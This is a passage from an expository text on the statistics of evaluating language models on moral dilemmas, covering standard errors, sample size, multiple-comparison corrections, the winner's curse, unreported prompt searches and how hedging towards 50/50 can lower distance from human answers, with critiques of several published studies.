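These are standard errors for single scores, and pairing may remove some of the similarity within a cluster. But if the 200 dilemmas in the persona study were five variants each of 40 stories, and the differences within a story had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would rise from 0.011 to 0.018.

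### The Greatest Good Benchmark

*The Greatest Good Benchmark* (Marraffini, Cotton and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 models with people on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. Five of the scale's nine statements measure impartial beneficence, such as the claim that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need. The other four measure instrumental harm, such as the claim that innocent people must sometimes die if this saves more people overall. Each model rated its agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, ten times for each of six versions of the instructions. This gave 540 responses per model, 300 on beneficence and 240 on harm. The human averages, 3.65 for beneficence and 3.31 for harm, come from an earlier survey of 282 people.

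The paper marks 22 of 25 model averages as significantly different from the human ones, after dropping five because the answers were too inconsistent. It doesn't give the sample size or the degrees of freedom of its t-test. According to the main text, the means and standard deviations use all 540 responses, but the six instruction versions were also averaged for each statement. The appendix states that "independence is assumed", but only for a different test of whether GPT-3.5's answers to a single statement change with the instructions, for which repeated answers are the right unit.

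The published results don't show which unit the t-test used either. Llama 3 70B averaged 4.01 on beneficence with a standard deviation of 1.75. If the 300 responses were independent, the standard error would be 0.10 and the p-value about 0.0004, yet the paper marks this difference as not significant. It is also very unlikely that the test used the four statements as its units, because the paper reports p-values below 0.0001 for several models on harm, and with four units that would require a difference of about 28 standard errors. The test probably used some number of units between four and 300.

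The people in the survey rated the same nine statements, so a claim about those statements alone doesn't need to allow for differences between statements. For such a claim, most of the large gaps are reliable. For example, Gemma 1.1 7B averaged 6.14 on beneficence, while humans averaged 3.65 with a standard error of only 0.07.

Marraffini and colleagues go further and conclude that most models strongly endorse impartial beneficence and reject instrumental harm in general. They base this on only five statements about beneficence and four about harm. In the worst case, all the variation in a model's responses comes from differences between statements. Llama 3 70B's standard error would then be 0.88, and of the 25 averages, only Gemma's on beneficence would be close to significance. The correct significance levels are somewhere between this worst case and the published ones, and calculating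 them would require results for each statement.

To check that the findings weren't peculiar to the original nine statements, the researchers had GPT-4 write more. Three experts reviewed the new statements, and the researchers tested nine models on the resulting 90. The averages were similar to the original ones in most cases, which supports the claim that the models' preferences extend beyond the original scale. No people rated the new statements, though, so we can't tell whether the gap between models and people also extends beyond it. The comparison between the two sets also has p-values around 10<sup>−15</sup>, which are hard to explain unless the test counted repeated responses as independent.

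### When the test set is small

Clustered standard errors wouldn't fix an analysis with five statements, because the formula needs many clusters. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, used simulations to test clustered standard errors and related methods. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the bell-curve approximation behind "plus or minus 1.96 standard errors".

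A simulation study drew 100 true accuracies uniformly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 test sets for each, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and smaller test sets did worse. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less than 95% of the time. When questions were clustered, neither the ordinary nor the clustered standard error gave correct intervals in small samples. Intervals for comparing two models were also incorrect in small samples, whether or not the comparison was paired.

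The usual confidence interval fails most obviously when agreement is 0% or 100%. If a model matches the human majority on all 20 dilemmas, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which uses a better approximation for proportions, runs from 84% to 100%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval for a single proportion. The Bayesian method initially treats every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then updates on the results. For 20 correct out of 20, it gives almost the same range as Wilson. For two models tested on the same questions, they recommend a Bayesian method that also estimates how strongly the models' results are correlated. They also suggest Bayesian intervals for clustered questions and F1 scores, and provide code for all of these methods.

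The main simulations favour the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true accuracies are drawn from the same distribution that those methods assume. In further simulations with other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the usual ones. All the scores were binary, so the 92.5% doesn't apply directly to distances. The differences in the persona study can be positive or negative and average close to zero, far from their limits of −1 and 1, so the usual interval is probably adequate with 200 dilemmas. It might not be adequate with 20 dilemmas, or if a few of the differences are very large.

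### What 200 dilemmas can detect

The minimum detectable difference is the smallest true difference that a study would detect with a given probability, conventionally 80%. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. The standard error in the persona study is 0.011, so the minimum detectable difference is 2.8 × 0.011, or about 0.03. A true fall of 0.01 would be significant in only about 16% of such studies.

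To detect a fall of 0.01 with 80% probability, the researcher would need

$$n = \left(\frac{2.8 \times 0.15}{0.01}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}760$$

dilemmas. Small studies also exaggerate the effects they do find. With 200 dilemmas, only an observed fall of at least 0.021 is significant, so if the true fall is 0.01, every significant fall will be at least twice too large.

More runs per dilemma help only with the part of the variation that comes from repeat noise. Miller's formula separates the two parts:

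$$\text{minimum detectable difference} = 2.8\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B}{n}}$$

Here ω² is the variance between items in the true effect of the prompt, σ² is the repeat variance under each prompt, and *K* is the number of runs. If the 0.15 came from 100 runs per prompt with shares around 0.7, repeat noise accounts for 0.0042 of the total variance of 0.0225, and ω² accounts for the rest.

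| Runs per prompt on each of 200 dilemmas | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.049 |
| 20 | 0.039 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| Unlimited | 0.027 |

Increasing the number of runs from 10 to 100 is well worth it, but even with unlimited runs, the researcher would need about 1,430 dilemmas to detect a fall of 0.01. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, because this makes choice shares more extreme, which can make items differ more from each other. In one of his examples, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 triples the variance between questions.

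Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969 to detect a difference of 3 percentage points. But Miller miscalculates the variance of the difference between the two sets of scores in this example. If each set has variance 1/12 and their correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is 1/12, not 1/9, so about 730 questions are enough. The number needed depends on this variance, which a researcher can estimate from a pilot study.

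### What software does automatically

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library that runs most of these tests on a table with one row per item and model. To compare two prompts, a researcher can enter them as if they were two models. The library offers the sign-reversing permutation test, a bootstrap test and McNemar's test, each with a bootstrap interval for the difference. It computes the permutation test exactly for up to 12 items. It can also resample whole clusters, estimate how many items a study needs, and correct for multiple tests. Chandrahas checked the routines against an established statistics package or by listing every possible outcome.

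The researcher still has to decide what counts as a cluster, and the library can't group 2,000 rows into the 200 dilemmas they came from unless the table identifies the dilemmas. The library's quick sample-size formula compares two proportions, so it works for agreement with the majority but not for mean distance. The paper doesn't describe a way to resample dilemmas and human respondents together, so for the persona study the researcher would have to write that step herself. She would also have to compute the distance on each dilemma before using the library.

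## Testing many prompt conditions at once

The persona study compared one new prompt with a default. Many dilemma studies try a list of prompts, and the longer the list, the more likely some prompt is to look like an improvement by chance. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 language models on 27 trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley is typically heading for someone and the model has to decide whether to pull a lever. All ten framings of the prompt told the model to answer as an ethics expert. Nine also named an outlook to follow, such as utilitarianism or familial loyalty, and the default named none. Each model answered each problem once per framing, for a total of 3,780 answers.

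### What the trolley study reports

The human figures are votes on *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a public collection that includes the classic dilemma and joke versions of it involving lobsters and time machines. By 16 June 2025, the first problem had 15.3 million votes and the last had 6.9 million. As in the Moral Machine, the sample is huge but self-selected, and the voters had no instructions to answer as ethics experts.

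| Framing | "Yes" answers | KL divergence from people | Difference from default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 67% | 0.68 | −0.08 |
| Altruism | 76% | 0.72 | −0.04 |
| Virtue ethics | 80% | 0.73 | −0.03 |
| Lawful alignment | 37% | 0.74 | −0.02 |
| Safety first | 44% | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| Default | 66% | 0.76 | |
| Egoism | 61% | 0.76 | 0 |
| Deontology | 63% | 0.77 | +0.01 |
| Familial loyalty | 31% | 0.78 | +0.02 |
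| Utilitarianism | 82% | 0.82 | +0.06 |

The framings clearly changed the models' choices, since the share of "yes" answers (pull the lever) ranged from 31% to 82%. It is much less clear whether any framing brought those choices closer to people's, because the paper gives no confidence intervals or significance tests for the divergences. It also doesn't state which set of shares comes first in the formula, or how the calculation handles cases where a model never picks an option, which can make the divergence infinite.

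The size of the numbers would make sense if the study scored each answer separately and used the model's distribution as the first argument of the divergence. Each score would then be −ln of the share of voters who gave the same answer as the model. Choosing by coin toss would score about 0.8 on these problems, so the default prompt would be barely better than a coin toss and the utilitarian framing would be no better.

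Some of the published figures are inconsistent. With one answer from each of 14 models, the share of "yes" answers to a problem must be a multiple of one fourteenth, but the paper reports 41%, 56% and 81%, which would fit 16 or 17 answers. Its table of individual choices has columns for 15 models, not 14. Public support for self-sacrifice is 82% in the text, but in the vote table only 38% would sacrifice themselves to save five people.

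Ding and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fairness, altruism and virtue ethics form a "sweet zone", and they recommend these framings as default prompts. In an appendix, they define the zone as framings with a divergence below 0.75 and fewer than 6% of answers contradicting their own explanations. The contradiction rates for fairness and altruism both round to 6%. The researchers don't say whether they set the zone's limits before seeing the results.

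### Deciding which tests form a family

Testing each of the nine framings against the default in each of the 14 models requires 126 tests. If no framing had any effect, about six tests would still be significant at the 5% level on average (126 × 0.05 = 6.3). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 99.8%.

A family of tests is the set of comparisons over which a study should control its false positives. A test belongs to the family for a claim if a significant result on that test would have allowed the researcher to make the claim. The last column below shows the simplest correction, which is 0.05 divided by the number of tests.

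| Claim | Tests in the family | Threshold for each p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, chosen in advance, brings the average model closer | 1 | 0.05 |
| Some framing brings the average model closer than the default does | 9 | 0.0056 |
| Some pair of framings differs | 45 | 0.0011 |
| Some framing brings some model closer | 126 | 0.0004 |

The number of tests includes those the researcher ran but left out of the paper. It also grows with the number of alternative scores, so a researcher who would accept an improvement in any of three distance measures has three times as many tests.

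Whether fairness has a significant advantage can depend on how many tests the analysis corrects for. With the 27 problems as the units of analysis, a fall of 0.08 reaches p < 0.05 as a single planned test if the standard deviation of the differences is below about 0.20. If it is corrected as one of nine tests, the standard deviation must be below about 0.14. The paper doesn't report this standard deviation.

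In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Jamie Cummins tested whether three features of a simulation, such as the kind of model, predicted five measures of how well simulated survey answers matched real ones. He treated the five tests for each feature as a family and used a threshold of 0.01. Two results, with p-values of 0.016 and 0.040, were significant before this correction but not after it. Treating all 15 tests as one family would have given the same results, because the other seven significant p-values were below 0.001. But when p-values fall between the possible thresholds, a researcher who defines the family after seeing them can choose the definition that keeps a preferred result significant. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* therefore advises researchers to specify their plan for multiple tests in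 advance.

### Three corrections applied to ten p-values

Suppose a study compares ten new prompts with a default and gets the p-values below, sorted from smallest to largest. Seven are under 0.05.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | all three |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | all three |
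| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | none |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | none |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.005 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | none |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.005 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | none |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.005 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | none |

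Bonferroni's method compares every p-value with 0.05/10 and keeps two results.

Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next smallest with 0.05/9, then 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. Here, three results remain significant, and the method stops at the fourth because its p-value, 0.022, is greater than 0.05/7.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method works up from the bottom of the list, comparing the p-value at each rank *k* with a threshold of 0.05 × *k*/10, and stops at the first one that meets its threshold. Here that is 0.024 at rank 5, where the threshold is 0.025. The first five results are therefore significant, including 0.022, which misses its own threshold of 0.020.

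The Bonferroni and Holm methods both keep the chance of any false positive in the family of tests at or below 5%. Holm's method never yields fewer significant results than Bonferroni's, so there is little reason to use Bonferroni except that it is easy to do by hand and gives matching confidence intervals.

Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false discovery rate. Over many studies, false positives will make up on average at most 5% of a study's significant results, counting a study with no significant results as 0%. This doesn't mean that each of the five results above has a 95% chance of being real. The method suits a first screening of many prompts, when a follow-up study will retest the promising ones. Holm suits a paper that will recommend a particular prompt based on its p-value.

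A significance threshold corrected for multiple comparisons can be too small for a permutation test to reach. With 1,000 random permutations, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.001, but a family of 126 tests requires a p-value below 0.0004.

### When the tests share a default

The nine comparisons in the trolley study all use the same default answers. If the default happened to do badly on these 27 problems, all nine framings would look better. When every condition has the same amount of independent noise, any two of these comparisons have a correlation of 0.5.

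Correlation between tests doesn't change the expected number of false positives, 6.3 in 126 tests. But the false positives cluster, so many studies would have none and a few would have dozens. A researcher who sees several framings beat the default therefore can't treat them as independent confirmations.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of any false positive no matter how the tests are correlated, but they are stricter than necessary when the correlation is positive. In the extreme case, if ten tests always give the same result, the chance of a false positive is 5% without correction and 0.5% with Bonferroni.

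The standard proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and certain kinds of positive dependence. It doesn't cover two-sided comparisons with a shared default, although the method usually works well for them. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli is valid under any dependence between tests. It divides each threshold by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10 = 2.93, which would leave only two significant results in the table.

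Resampling can account for the correlation among the nine comparisons. The researcher shuffles the ten framing labels within each problem, recomputes the nine average differences from the default, and records the largest. After several thousand shuffles, she compares each observed difference with the cutoff for the top 5% of these maxima. Shuffling assumes that all ten framings are equivalent, so it is better suited to testing whether the framings differ at all than to identifying which ones differ.

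### Corrected p-values in ProMoral-Bench

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani et al., 2026) compares ten prompting strategies on GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1. The strategies include asking directly, giving the model a role, and showing it five solved examples ("few-shot"). Three of the four tasks score moral judgements against human labels, including verdicts from "Am I the Asshole", and the fourth measures whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

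To compare two strategies, Thomas and colleagues ran McNemar's test separately for each model, on the items that both strategies had in common. They then combined the four results with Stouffer's method, which turns each p-value into a signed *z*-score and computes

$$Z = \frac{z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4}{\sqrt{4}}$$

With invented scores of 1.2, 1.5, 0.9 and 1.4, no single model's difference is significant, but the combined *Z* is 2.5 (p = 0.012). Combining the models also replaces four tests with one, so the family of comparisons is smaller. Finally, Thomas and colleagues applied Holm's correction within each family.

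Stouffer's formula assumes independent results, but the four models answered many of the same items. If an item that favours one strategy in GPT-4.1 tends to favour it in Claude too, the combined p-value is too small. With a correlation of 0.3 between the four *z*-scores, the *Z* in the invented example drops from 2.5 to 1.8 and p rises to 0.07.

On the paper's combined measure, few-shot prompts with step-by-step reasoning scored 0.803, plain few-shot prompts 0.802 and role prompts 0.757. No two of these differed significantly (corrected p above 0.41). The paper concludes that the choice among them makes no material difference to the score. A large p-value can't establish that, especially after a correction for multiple tests, which raises p-values. Each model answered each prompt only once, so the intervals reflect variation from the choice of items but not variation between repeated answers.

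A model–strategy pair's combined score depends on the other pairs in the study, because on each measure the worst pair gets 0, the best gets 1, and the rest fall in between. The combined score is the harmonic mean of a competence part and a safety part, so it is low if either part is low.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Safe responses | Score without D | Score with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
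| B | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.50 | 0.70 | | 0 |

Adding the very inaccurate strategy D moves B ahead of A, although neither A nor B has changed. D stretches the accuracy scale, so B's three-point disadvantage nearly disappears. Something similar may have happened in the real study, where two strategies have competence scores around 0.14 and the other eight score between 0.69 and 0.97. Adding or removing a model can have the same effect. Thomas and colleagues warn readers not to compare the combined score across studies, and they publish its two parts alongside it.

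### An overall test and a mixed model

Before testing nine framings one by one, a researcher can test whether the ten framings differ at all, using an analysis of variance or the label shuffling above. If this overall test isn't significant, she stops. If it is, she still has to correct the individual tests. Suppose familial loyalty has a huge effect and the other eight framings have none. The overall test will nearly always be significant, and eight uncorrected independent tests would have a 34% chance of at least one false positive. The overall test can also miss an effect when only one framing has one, because it averages that framing with eight that have no effect.

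A mixed model like the one for the persona study can also cover many framings, language models and wordings at once. Let *y* be the distance from people for framing *f*, item *i*, language model *m* and wording *w*. Then

$$y_{fimw} = \mu + \beta_f + a_i + b_m + c_{fw} + (\beta a)_{fi} + (\beta b)_{fm} + \varepsilon_{fimw}$$

Here β<sub>f</sub> is the average effect of the framing, which the researcher wants to know. The terms *a*, *b* and *c* are random effects: they treat the items, models and wordings as samples from larger sets. The two terms in brackets allow a framing to help on some items or models more than on others. For the difference between a framing and the default, the standard error is roughly

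$$SE \approx \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{item}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{model}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{wording}}{W}}$$

where each σ is the standard deviation of that difference across items, models or wordings, and *I*, *M* and *W* are the numbers of each.

Suppose the standard deviations for items, models and wordings are 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08. With 27 items, 14 models and one wording per framing, the standard error is 0.093. Doubling the number of models lowers it only to 0.091, while using five wordings per framing instead lowers it to 0.059. The trolley study appears to have one wording per framing, so no analysis can separate the effect of fairness from the effect of the wording used to describe it. According to an appendix, the prompts also differed in form, with a single-sentence slogan for utilitarianism and several rules for virtue ethics.

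Researchers disagree about which terms should be random. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats items and prompt variants as random but language models as fixed, because researchers usually pick models deliberately and don't want to generalise beyond them. A claim about language models in general requires treating models as random, and even then 14 models from six companies are a poor sample. Data from only three or four models provide little information about how much models vary.

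As in the persona study, leaving out the bracketed terms can make the p-values too small. *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025) used a mixed model to compare many prompts with one baseline in a recommendation task. Its formula lets the average score differ between users, models and metrics, but assumes that each prompt has the same effect for every user and model.

A mixed model still produces nine differences from the default, so it also needs a correction for multiple comparisons. For example, *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) fitted one mixed model to 29,140 scores, with random effects for participants and questions, and then compared the language models in pairs with Holm's correction.

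### Why the best prompt looks better than it is

Suppose ten prompts are equally good and each measured score has an independent standard error of 0.01. The best of the ten will on average beat its true value by

$$1.54 \times 0.01 \approx 0.015$$

where 1.54 is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard bell curve. With 50 prompts the figure is 0.022, and with 100 it is 0.025. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It is strongest when the prompts are about equally good, because then only luck decides which one wins.

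The divergences of the ten framings in the trolley study have a standard deviation of 0.038. Sampling error alone could produce that spread if each framing's average had an independent standard error of about 0.04. The best of ten equally good framings would then be, on average, 0.06 below the mean of the ten. The fairness framing is 0.07 below the mean. The true standard errors are unknown, but 0.04 is plausible with only 27 problems.

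The same thing happens further down a ranking. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among models with the same true performance, scores near the top tend to be too high and those near the bottom too low. Keeping the test questions secret doesn't help, because the error comes from which questions are in the test. The paper estimates the bias by repeatedly drawing a subset of the tasks and re-ranking the models.

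The usual remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and estimate its score on another. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that this matters even though nobody trains the model on the items, because the researcher has still used them to pick the prompt. With 200 dilemmas, the researcher could try all the prompts on 100 and then compare only the winner with the default on the other 100. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.15, as in the persona study, the final standard error is 0.015 instead of the 0.011 that all 200 dilemmas would give, but the estimate is unbiased and there is only one test to run. Variants of the same story should stay in the same half.

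*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured the bias in systems that repeatedly revise an instruction and keep the versions that score best. After 19 rounds, the gain on the items used for selection overstated the real gain by 10.8 percentage points on average for the smallest item sets and by 1.8 points for the largest. Scoring only the first and last instructions on 64 fresh items gave an unbiased estimate. Shrinkage, which pulls each measured advantage towards the average to allow for noise, removed most of the bias on average, but for particular settings the estimate could still be more than eight points off.

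When the same people answer every item, the chosen prompt may also fit the quirks of those people, so the researcher should split the respondents too. Cummins did this with 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires. He had language models imitate them in 252 ways and picked the version that best reproduced the correlation between the questionnaires in one half of the people. That version's error was 0.003 in that half and 0.381 in the other. The human correlation was 0.165 in one half and 0.357 in the other, so the winning version mostly matched noise. In a second study, with 500 respondents and 66 versions, the winner's score fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. Each result comes from a single random split, but the contrast suggests that a small human sample makes the winner's curse much worse.

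### Searches that nobody reports

Readers can correct for the number of prompts a study tried only if the study reports it. Cummins shows how much a researcher could change a result by trying many versions of a simulation and reporting only one. In the first study, the real correlation between two questionnaires was 0.26, while the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. One version came close with 0.24, but raising its temperature from 1 to 1.5 changed the result to −0.18. The second study ran 66 versions of a well-known simulation of American voters. The original simulation had scored 0.72 on a measure of how well it reproduced the relations between survey answers. The 53 versions that gave usable results scored from 0.23 to 0.84. All these versions were defensible, so a researcher could have reported almost any of them.

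Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied the same problem in text annotation, where models label texts and researchers then test hypotheses on the labels. They used 18 models and five to seven prompts for each of 37 tasks, and tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than another's. For 94.4% of the hypotheses that weren't significant with human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. For 68.3% of the hypotheses that were significant with human labels, at least one combination produced a significant effect in the opposite direction.

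The 94.4% is less alarming given the number of attempts. Eighteen models with five prompts make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. The error rates for researchers who pick a single combination without searching are more worrying, averaging about 31% for the largest models and 50% for the smallest. Errors were most common when the p-value was near 0.05. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if it differs from the one based on human labels, which can itself be wrong. They distinguish "LLM hacking" from the older practice of p-hacking because the flexibility is in how researchers produce the data rather than in how they analyse it. Corrections for multiple tests help with both only if the paper lists everything the researchers tried.

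Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes that researchers publish their plan before they collect data. The plan would give the exact model versions, the full text of every prompt, the settings, the main outcome and the rules for handling refusals. It would also describe the pilot work, including how many prompts the researchers tried and on which models. To illustrate, Vaccaro tested in 2,430 ways whether an irrelevant number in the question sways models' answers, and the measured effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

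Horton and colleagues argue that preregistration makes little sense when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this low cost is what makes unreported searches so easy. Publishing the code lets anyone rerun the study, but it doesn't replace preregistration, because the code reproduces only the version that the researchers chose to publish. A harder problem is that researchers can test many conditions first and then register the one that worked best. In Vaccaro's template, researchers confirm that data collection hasn't begun, but nobody can easily check this.

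A study that scores models against human answers to dilemmas has a test set that can be held back, which Vaccaro notes is often missing from other experiments on models. Someone outside the team could withhold the human answers to half of the dilemmas until the researchers have registered their prompt, distance measure and family of tests. A secret search over prompts would then do little to inflate the final score, because the researchers couldn't see the answers they were trying to match.

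## Deciding whether a small shift is a real change

With the nurse persona, the model's average distance from people fell from 0.29 to 0.28. A drop like this could mean that a new prompt has made the model better at predicting what people would choose. Three other explanations would also account for it, and each needs its own check.

| Explanation for the lower distance | Check |
|---|---|
| Chance: the fall depends on these dilemmas or these runs | A confidence interval for the paired difference, on dilemmas that played no part in choosing the prompt |
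| Wording: many harmless rewordings would move the distance as much | Several wordings of both prompts, and a neutral added sentence such as "You are a person" |
| Hedging: the model's choice shares moved towards 50/50 on every item | A comparison with the default answers mixed with coin flips |
| Better match: the shares rose where people's are high and fell where people's are low | Correlation with the human shares and agreement with the majority, item by item |

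Several of these can be true at once. A confidence interval over dilemmas can't detect a wording effect, because every dilemma in the condition uses the same added sentence. Showing that the change exceeds the noise floor isn't enough either, because the noise floor measures only the variation between repeats of the same prompt. Wording effects do occur in Moral Machine studies. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to replacing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgements don't hold up.

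### How hedging lowers the distance

If people split 60/40 between A and B on one dilemma and 40/60 on another, a model that always picks A is 0.40 from the human share of A on the first and 0.60 on the second, a mean distance of 0.50. A model that answers 50/50 everywhere is only 0.10 away on both, although it uses no information about either dilemma. A partial move towards 50/50 also reduces the distance. If a new prompt makes the always-A model pick A or B with equal probability on half of its runs, its share of A falls to 0.75 and its mean distance halves to 0.25.

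In general, replacing a proportion λ of a model's runs with coin flips changes its share from *q* to

$$q' = (1-\lambda)\,q + \frac{\lambda}{2}$$

This pulls every share towards 0.5 by the same factor, so it leaves the Pearson correlation with the human shares unchanged. In the invented example below, two prompts reduce the distance equally, but only one improves the match.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Mean distance | Correlation with people | Majorities matched |
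|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.30 | | | |
| Default prompt | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.32 | 2 of 4 |
| Hedging prompt | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 2 of 4 |
| Matching prompt | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 4 of 4 |
| Coin flip | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.15 | undefined | |

The coin flip has the smallest distance of all, so the distance alone would favour the one method that ignores the dilemmas completely.

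A researcher can also measure how much of a gain goes beyond hedging. She replaces some of the default runs with coin flips until the default's shares are, on average, as far from 50/50 as the new prompt's. She then compares how far the mixture and the new answers are from people's answers. The matching prompt's shares are 0.35 from 50/50 on average and the default's are 0.50, so she replaces 30% of the default runs. The mixture is 0.30 from people's answers and the matching prompt is 0.20, so 0.10 of the matching prompt's gain goes beyond hedging. For the hedging prompt, the mixture and the new answers are identical, so none of its gain goes beyond hedging.

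Raising the temperature is also a form of hedging, although it doesn't shrink all shares by the same factor. It preserves the order of the shares on two-option items, so the Spearman correlation stays the same.

Including dilemmas on which nearly everyone agrees makes hedging easier to spot, because a 50/50 forecast does well only where people are divided. On truly divided dilemmas, it may be the right forecast. A media release from Harvard's Ash Center describes models whose responses called tragic trade-offs difficult but resolved them almost uniformly, whereas people in earlier research had chosen roughly at random. Making such a model less certain would bring its shares closer to people's on those items, but would not show that the model can identify which dilemmas divide people.

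### Dropouts in Confidence

Kwon, Vecchietti and colleagues (2025), in *Dropouts in Confidence*, deliberately made models less certain and found that most models' choices moved closer to people's. They used dropout, which randomly switches off some of a model's internal connections. Developers normally use dropout only during training, but Kwon and colleagues applied it while the models were answering, at rates of 5% and 10%, and only in the attention layers. These layers determine how much a model draws on each piece of the text.

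The study covered 32 open models from six families. Each model answered 10,000 random Moral Machine scenarios, and its alignment score was the usual Euclidean distance between its nine AMCEs and the human ones.

| Model | No dropout | 5% dropout | 10% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.686 | 0.631 | 0.522 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.958 | 0.964 | 1.066 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.170 | 1.262 | 1.291 |
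| Gemma 2 27B | 1.419 | 1.405 | 1.419 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.808 | 1.663 | 1.300 |
| Average of all 32 models | 1.30 | 1.26 | 1.16 |

At 10% dropout, 24 models moved closer to human choices, seven moved further away and one didn't change. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time, so chance is unlikely to explain the overall pattern. This evidence is a little weaker than it looks because models from one family aren't fully independent. Wording doesn't explain the pattern either, although it affects the size of the gain. When the researchers relabelled the options "A" and "B", most of the gains remained, but Llama 3.2 3B's shrank from 0.28 to 0.11.

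Hedging is much harder to rule out. The paper gives no score for random answers, but coin flips would be about 1.1 to 1.2 from the human profile, so the average model went from somewhat worse than a coin flip to about as good as one. Distance fell by an average of 0.21 for the 18 models that started above 1.2, but by only 0.07 for the other 14. Hedging could also explain gains among models that started closer to the human profile than a coin flip, if they exaggerated human preferences. Kwon and colleagues attribute the gain of one such model, Llama 3.1 70B, mainly to reduced overconfidence.

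They also report that dropout could worsen the match on some attributes, including age and species. People strongly prefer to spare the young and to spare humans over pets, so a general move towards 50/50 would reduce the match on these attributes.

The strongest evidence against hedging seems to come from the study's measures of uncertainty. Entropy is 0 when a model is certain and 1 when it is split 50/50. Kwon and colleagues calculated it in two ways on a separate set of 9,000 scenarios:

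- Conditional entropy is the model's average uncertainty within single scenarios.
- Total entropy is the uncertainty of its average choice share over all scenarios.

Mutual information is total entropy minus conditional entropy, and it normally measures how much the scenario determines the answer. Dropout raised total entropy and mutual information but hardly changed conditional entropy. The models therefore stayed about as confident in each answer as before, while their choices seem to have depended more on the scenario. Models with larger rises in mutual information also tended to move closer to human choices.

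Random dropout can raise mutual information without making a model more sensitive to the scenario. Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 95% in four fifths of the scenarios and 5% in the rest. Its total entropy is 0.78 and its conditional entropy is 0.29, so the mutual information is 0.49. If dropout instead randomly pushes the model to 95% in half of the scenarios and to 5% in the other half, conditional entropy is still 0.29, but total entropy rises to 1 and mutual information to 0.71. Each answer still looks confident, but which option it favors is random. If the study ran each scenario only once, its measure can't distinguish these random pushes from real sensitivity to the scenario. Running each scenario many times with different random dropouts would separate the two.

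Two results hint at something more than hedging. Qwen3 8B favoured saving fewer people without dropout and shifted towards saving more with it. If the preference really changed sign, mixing in coin flips can't explain it. Dropout also reduced the mean squared error between Qwen3 1.7B's answers and three annotators' choices on 100 question–answer pairs, from 0.369 to 0.263. If the researchers calculated this error from the model's probabilities, a constant 50% would have scored 0.25 or lower, which is better than the model with dropout. If they used single choices, coin flips would have scored at least 0.28, so the model with dropout did slightly better than chance. The researchers don't specify which they used, and they picked this model because it had improved the most.

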